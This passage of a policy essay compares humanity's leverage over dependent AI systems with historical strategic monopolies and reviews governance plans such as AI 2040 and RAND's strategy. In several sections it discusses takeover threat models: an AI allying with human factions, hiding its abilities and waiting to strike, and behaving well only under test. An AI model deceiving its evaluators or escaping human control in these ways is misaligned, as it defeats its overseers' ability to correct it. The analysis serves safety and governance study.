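The second premise was tested on a small scale in June 2026, when a government order led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models for everyone. The shutdown showed how quickly people can withdraw a leading model, but not how disruptive it would be to withdraw all of them, because customers could switch to others in the meantime. The uranium trade with Russia suggests that the disruption would grow with time. American power companies had come to rely on Russian fuel, so the ban that Congress passed in 2024 allowed exceptions, even though fuel is much easier to replace than a technology used throughout the economy.

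Acting together is even harder. American limits on encryption exports did not stop companies in other countries from making their own. Knowing when to act is also difficult. German officials had good evidence throughout the war that Enigma was insecure, but rival services kept parts of it from one another. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb in 1949, even after American aircraft caught radioactive traces of the test. No comparable detector exists for superintelligence, which governments might recognize only gradually.

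An AI could also exploit divisions among people. In Katja Grace's discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, pointed out that an AI would have local allies, as the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs and Incas did. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

The fourth premise has the least support. The Nunn-Lugar program got lasting results by blowing up missile silos, while the promises made to Ukraine in the same years did not last. AI does not yet have an equivalent of the demolished silo, and the closest would be a proven method of building systems that stay safe as they become more capable. AI companies plan to develop one partly by using AI to work on the problem, according to Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra in October 2025. None had said what share of its AI labor it would move to safety when the time came.

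### Differences that weaken human leverage

People will end AI's dependence on them if they build enough robots and automated factories, whereas Truman did not supply the uranium that ended the US atomic monopoly. The nearest precedent is the Marshall Plan. The United States shortened its own economic lead by helping Europe recover, but it wanted strong partners and knew roughly what kind of governments it was helping. A company that automates a chip factory keeps the profit but shares the loss of leverage over AI with everyone else, so no single company has much reason to hold back. Still, people can choose how fast to automate, while Truman could not control how fast the Soviet Union built reactors.

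The people who hold the advantage over AI are also divided into rival countries and companies. An American official may worry more about a Chinese lead in AI than about AI itself, and has some reason to. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* lists among the dangers of the future a single state or small group that gains a decisive technological advantage, such as superintelligence, and uses it to harm everyone else. Each country or company may fear that using its leverage over AI would make it fall behind the others.

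An AI that wanted to escape human control might also hide its abilities or wait. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that such a system could spend decades building trust and making itself essential to power grids, banks and hospitals, so that people could hardly resist by the time it acted openly. Any rising power has a similar reason to wait, as Germany had in the early 1930s.

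However, waiting would carry risks for an AI. Yampolskiy assumes that it could be practically immortal, but companies often replace their models. A system that waited might be retired before it was ready to act, and its successors might not share its aims. People might also get better at detecting what it was hiding.

### Differences that strengthen it

The people who build an AI system can inspect it, test copies of it in thousands of invented situations, retrain it and test it again. No government could do this to a rival. American officials in 1946 had to guess what Stalin wanted, and historians later had to piece it together from his cables.

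Crypto AG comes closest to this kind of access. Its secret owners could decide how other governments' cipher machines worked, but they depended on the customers not knowing this. An AI may well know that people are training and testing it, and if it does, good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how it will behave later. Modern War Institute argues that nuclear security means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers.

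Zaidi and Dafoe drew lessons from the Baruch Plan partly to apply them to AI, and in 2021 they listed the comparison's weaknesses.

| | Early nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| Secrecy | Heavy, though the basic science was known | More public and international |
| Economic value | Unclear at first, with only a few sites | Already large, with use around the world |
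| Danger | Easy to understand | More subtle and theoretical |
| Accidents | Easier to prevent | Harder, because the systems adapt |
| Verification | Others can detect tests and missiles from outside | Harder, and controls would disrupt more of industry |
| Strategic value | Levels off once a country can be sure of striking back | No obvious limit |

Most of these differences make AI harder to control than the bomb was. The row on secrecy is now dated, since in 2026 Anthropic kept its best model for finding software flaws from the public. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that the atomic talks followed a catastrophic war in which the world saw what the bomb did to two cities. Governments may have to decide about AI before they see a comparable demonstration. Zaidi and Dafoe thought today's great powers had an advantage over those of 1946 because they knew more about each other and their interests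 conflicted less completely.

They also urge care because the Baruch Plan is a single case, and one large shock could have changed how it ended. They advise studying how officials formed their beliefs and responded to information, and giving less weight to the talks' failure.

### AI as the rising side

The commitment problem looks worse when the rising side is an AI. An AI that depends on people has good reason to follow their rules. Once it is self-sufficient, nobody can make it keep its earlier promises, and when it made them it may have been unable to predict how it would act with that much freedom. In Powell's model of preventive war, a declining side that can't rely on the rising side's promises may do best to attack while it still can.

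However, "war" is a poor word for most of what people could do, such as stopping a training run, refusing to sell chips or cutting the power to a data center. In KatjaGrace's discussion, a reader named Sebastian Hagen thought a protective AI could act on a dangerous rival project's hardware without attacking anyone, and that "containment" or "interdiction" would describe this better. A company can also store a copy of a model before shutting it off and restart it later if the alarm was false, whereas governments cannot undo a war.

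These measures would be far less destructive than a war, so the model implies that people should be more willing to use them. But the model also assumes that the winner keeps the prize forever. Shutting down one AI system would not stop another company from building a similar one a few months later. The United States would have had the same problem if it had bombed Soviet atomic factories in 1948, because the surviving scientists would still have known how to build the bomb. A victory over one AI system would last only if people also controlled how anyone built the next one.

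People can also try to shape what the rising side wants, which the governments in Powell's model cannot do. An AI that reliably wanted to keep its promises would not need anyone to enforce them. If training produced an AI that only seemed to want this, people would again have to trust a stronger power's word. Slowing the shift in power would help in either case, because bargains in the model fail when power shifts too far in a single step.

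The word "war" does fit one possibility, fighting between countries over AI. A government that expected AI to give a rival a decisive strategic advantage would have the usual motives for preventive war, and it would have cities and soldiers to lose.

### Bostrom's doubt about restraint

The United States never used its atomic monopoly to attack, but Bostrom doubts that a powerful AI would show similar restraint. Dialogue Review summarizes three reasons he gives for why human groups may decline to use a decisive advantage.

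People dislike risking everything they have. Few would bet all their money on an even chance of doubling it, and a country will rarely risk all its territory to gain a tenth more. But an AI might value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Such an AI would accept a coin toss between losing everything and tripling its resources, because on average it would end up with one and a half times as much.

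Human groups also have trouble staying united. A faction that seizes power has to worry that some of its members will turn against it, while a single AI would not. KatjaGrace similarly argued that in 1945 the United States might have been able to dominate the world, but no small group of Americans could easily have done so.

The last reason concerns the objections to using the advantage. A nuclear strike on Soviet cities would have been expensive and morally appalling, and the public might not have supported it. A superintelligent AI might find a way to disarm every other country without killing anyone, and then even the people who controlled it would have much less reason to object.

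The United States probably could not have dominated the Soviet Union in 1947 even if it had tried, so its restraint during the atomic monopoly is weak evidence of how people behave when they could win. Bostrom's picture of a unified AI may also be wrong. KatjaGrace notes that AI systems could be far more capable than people as a whole without any one of them having a strategic advantage, if different people controlled different copies.

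Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissent for the same discussion in 2014, doubted that a small group would get so far ahead, because new technologies usually spread and a small team does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. AI companies have become much larger since then, which weakens his argument, but by the same arithmetic a company with $50 billion would still have to become 200 times more productive.

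An AI that still depended on people would have an additional reason for restraint that no human government had, because its power supply would fail if it killed everyone. This dependence gives people some protection against extinction, but much less against an AI that wanted to keep them alive and working for it.

### Plans for using the time

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose earlier scenario *AI 2027* ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power, published *AI 2040*, a plan for avoiding both. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo and his five co-authors think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The co-authors think that in this scenario it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. They recommend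 this plan, which they call Plan A, but do not predict that governments will follow it.

According to *Executive summary*, a short guide to the plan, countries would first declare their computing power and stop training new models. After long negotiations, training would resume, provided leading companies published their algorithms and gave others access to their models. Dozens of companies could then catch up with the leaders. Under an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction", countries would also place or design large data centers so that, if the deal collapsed, the chips could be destroyed before one side could use them to pull ahead. Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, adds that governments would auction permits for new computing power and robots. That would address the problem that people are themselves ending the period in which AI depends on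 them.

Plan A shares some of the Baruch Plan's difficulties. The survey of Soviet uranium would have exposed only the Soviet Union to attack, whereas Plan A deliberately makes both countries' data centers vulnerable. Hidden chips are a greater danger, and *Executive summary* warns that a longer pause gives a cheater more time to develop superintelligence in secret. If a small secret project could produce a superintelligence, a little cheating would matter as much as it would have in 1946, and far more than hiding a few warheads in orbit would have in 1967.

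Society would change quickly even with this slowdown. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says that economic growth would roughly double every year and that only 8 percent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. People could then put little pressure on AI by refusing to work, so they would have to rely on controlling chips and power, and on whatever they had learned about making AI safe.

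Kokotajlo also suggested smaller steps in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox. He proposed keeping track of chips and limiting the share of computing power companies can use for research, perhaps to 20 percent, with the rest serving customers. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing American progress would also slow China's. Baruch offered to give up American bombs only at the end of the process, whereas Kokotajlo would have the leading country move first. That would make the offer more believable, but the United States would lose part of its lead if China refused.

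RAND, an American research institute, is less willing to commit to one plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, describes the "Freedom of Action" strategy that RAND published in September. The United States would invest in AI safety, develop ways to verify agreements, prepare its security agencies and write emergency plans now, so that it could still choose among very different policies later. These range from racing ahead to a verified global halt. One option is to build hardened settlements where some people could survive if everything else failed.

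In RAND's view, the right choice depends on five things nobody knows yet: how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether governments can agree on restraint, whether one country can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's AI program. In an earlier RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also preferred resilience to an all-out race, and drew on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

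Keeping options open makes sense when so much is uncertain, but some options are lost with time. A government that waited to see whether restraint was possible might find that hidden chips or cheaper training methods had already made verification impractical. The country would be deliberately holding options in reserve only if it paid for the preparations. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks American policy so far mostly consists of going faster, and compares it to improving a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

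Both proposals borrow heavily from nuclear history, and Rebecca Gibbons thinks such borrowing is leading policy astray. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), she notes that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, and that the American energy secretary later called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She accepts the comparison only in that an American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a dangerous model. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage directly, a model does damage through the many people who use it after its release. She wants the government to have more time to deal with these threats.

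Her criticism applies to much of the evidence here, since most of the nine cases involve nuclear weapons. Public encryption is a better guide to some parts of the problem because private researchers and companies developed it, anyone could copy it, and no single test showed when governments had lost their lead.

### Lessons that survive the differences

Some lessons apply whether or not the other side is a government. One is that officials should not rely on a forecast to decide when to start preparing. Cotra and Lee forecast dates decades apart, but better methods for inspecting AI systems and tracking chips would be useful on either timetable, just as spy satellites were useful however many missiles the Soviet Union had.

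The people and tools for using an advantage also have to be in place before they are needed. If AI systems begin to produce safety research faster than people can check it, checking will limit what anyone gains from it, as repair work did in Project Glasswing. A company that waited until then to decide how much computing power to devote to safety would be deciding under the heaviest competitive pressure it had ever faced.

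Physical changes outlasted promises in the 1990s, but a very capable AI might find a way around physical limits, so limits on chips and robots mainly gain time. Afterward, people would have to rely for protection on what they had learned about shaping an AI's aims.

Finally, a holder has to know how large its advantage is. Truman seems not to have known until 1947 how few atomic bombs the United States had. Cotra could only guess how many people today's AI systems depend on, and she would like someone to count them every year across the whole chain of production, from mines to data centers.
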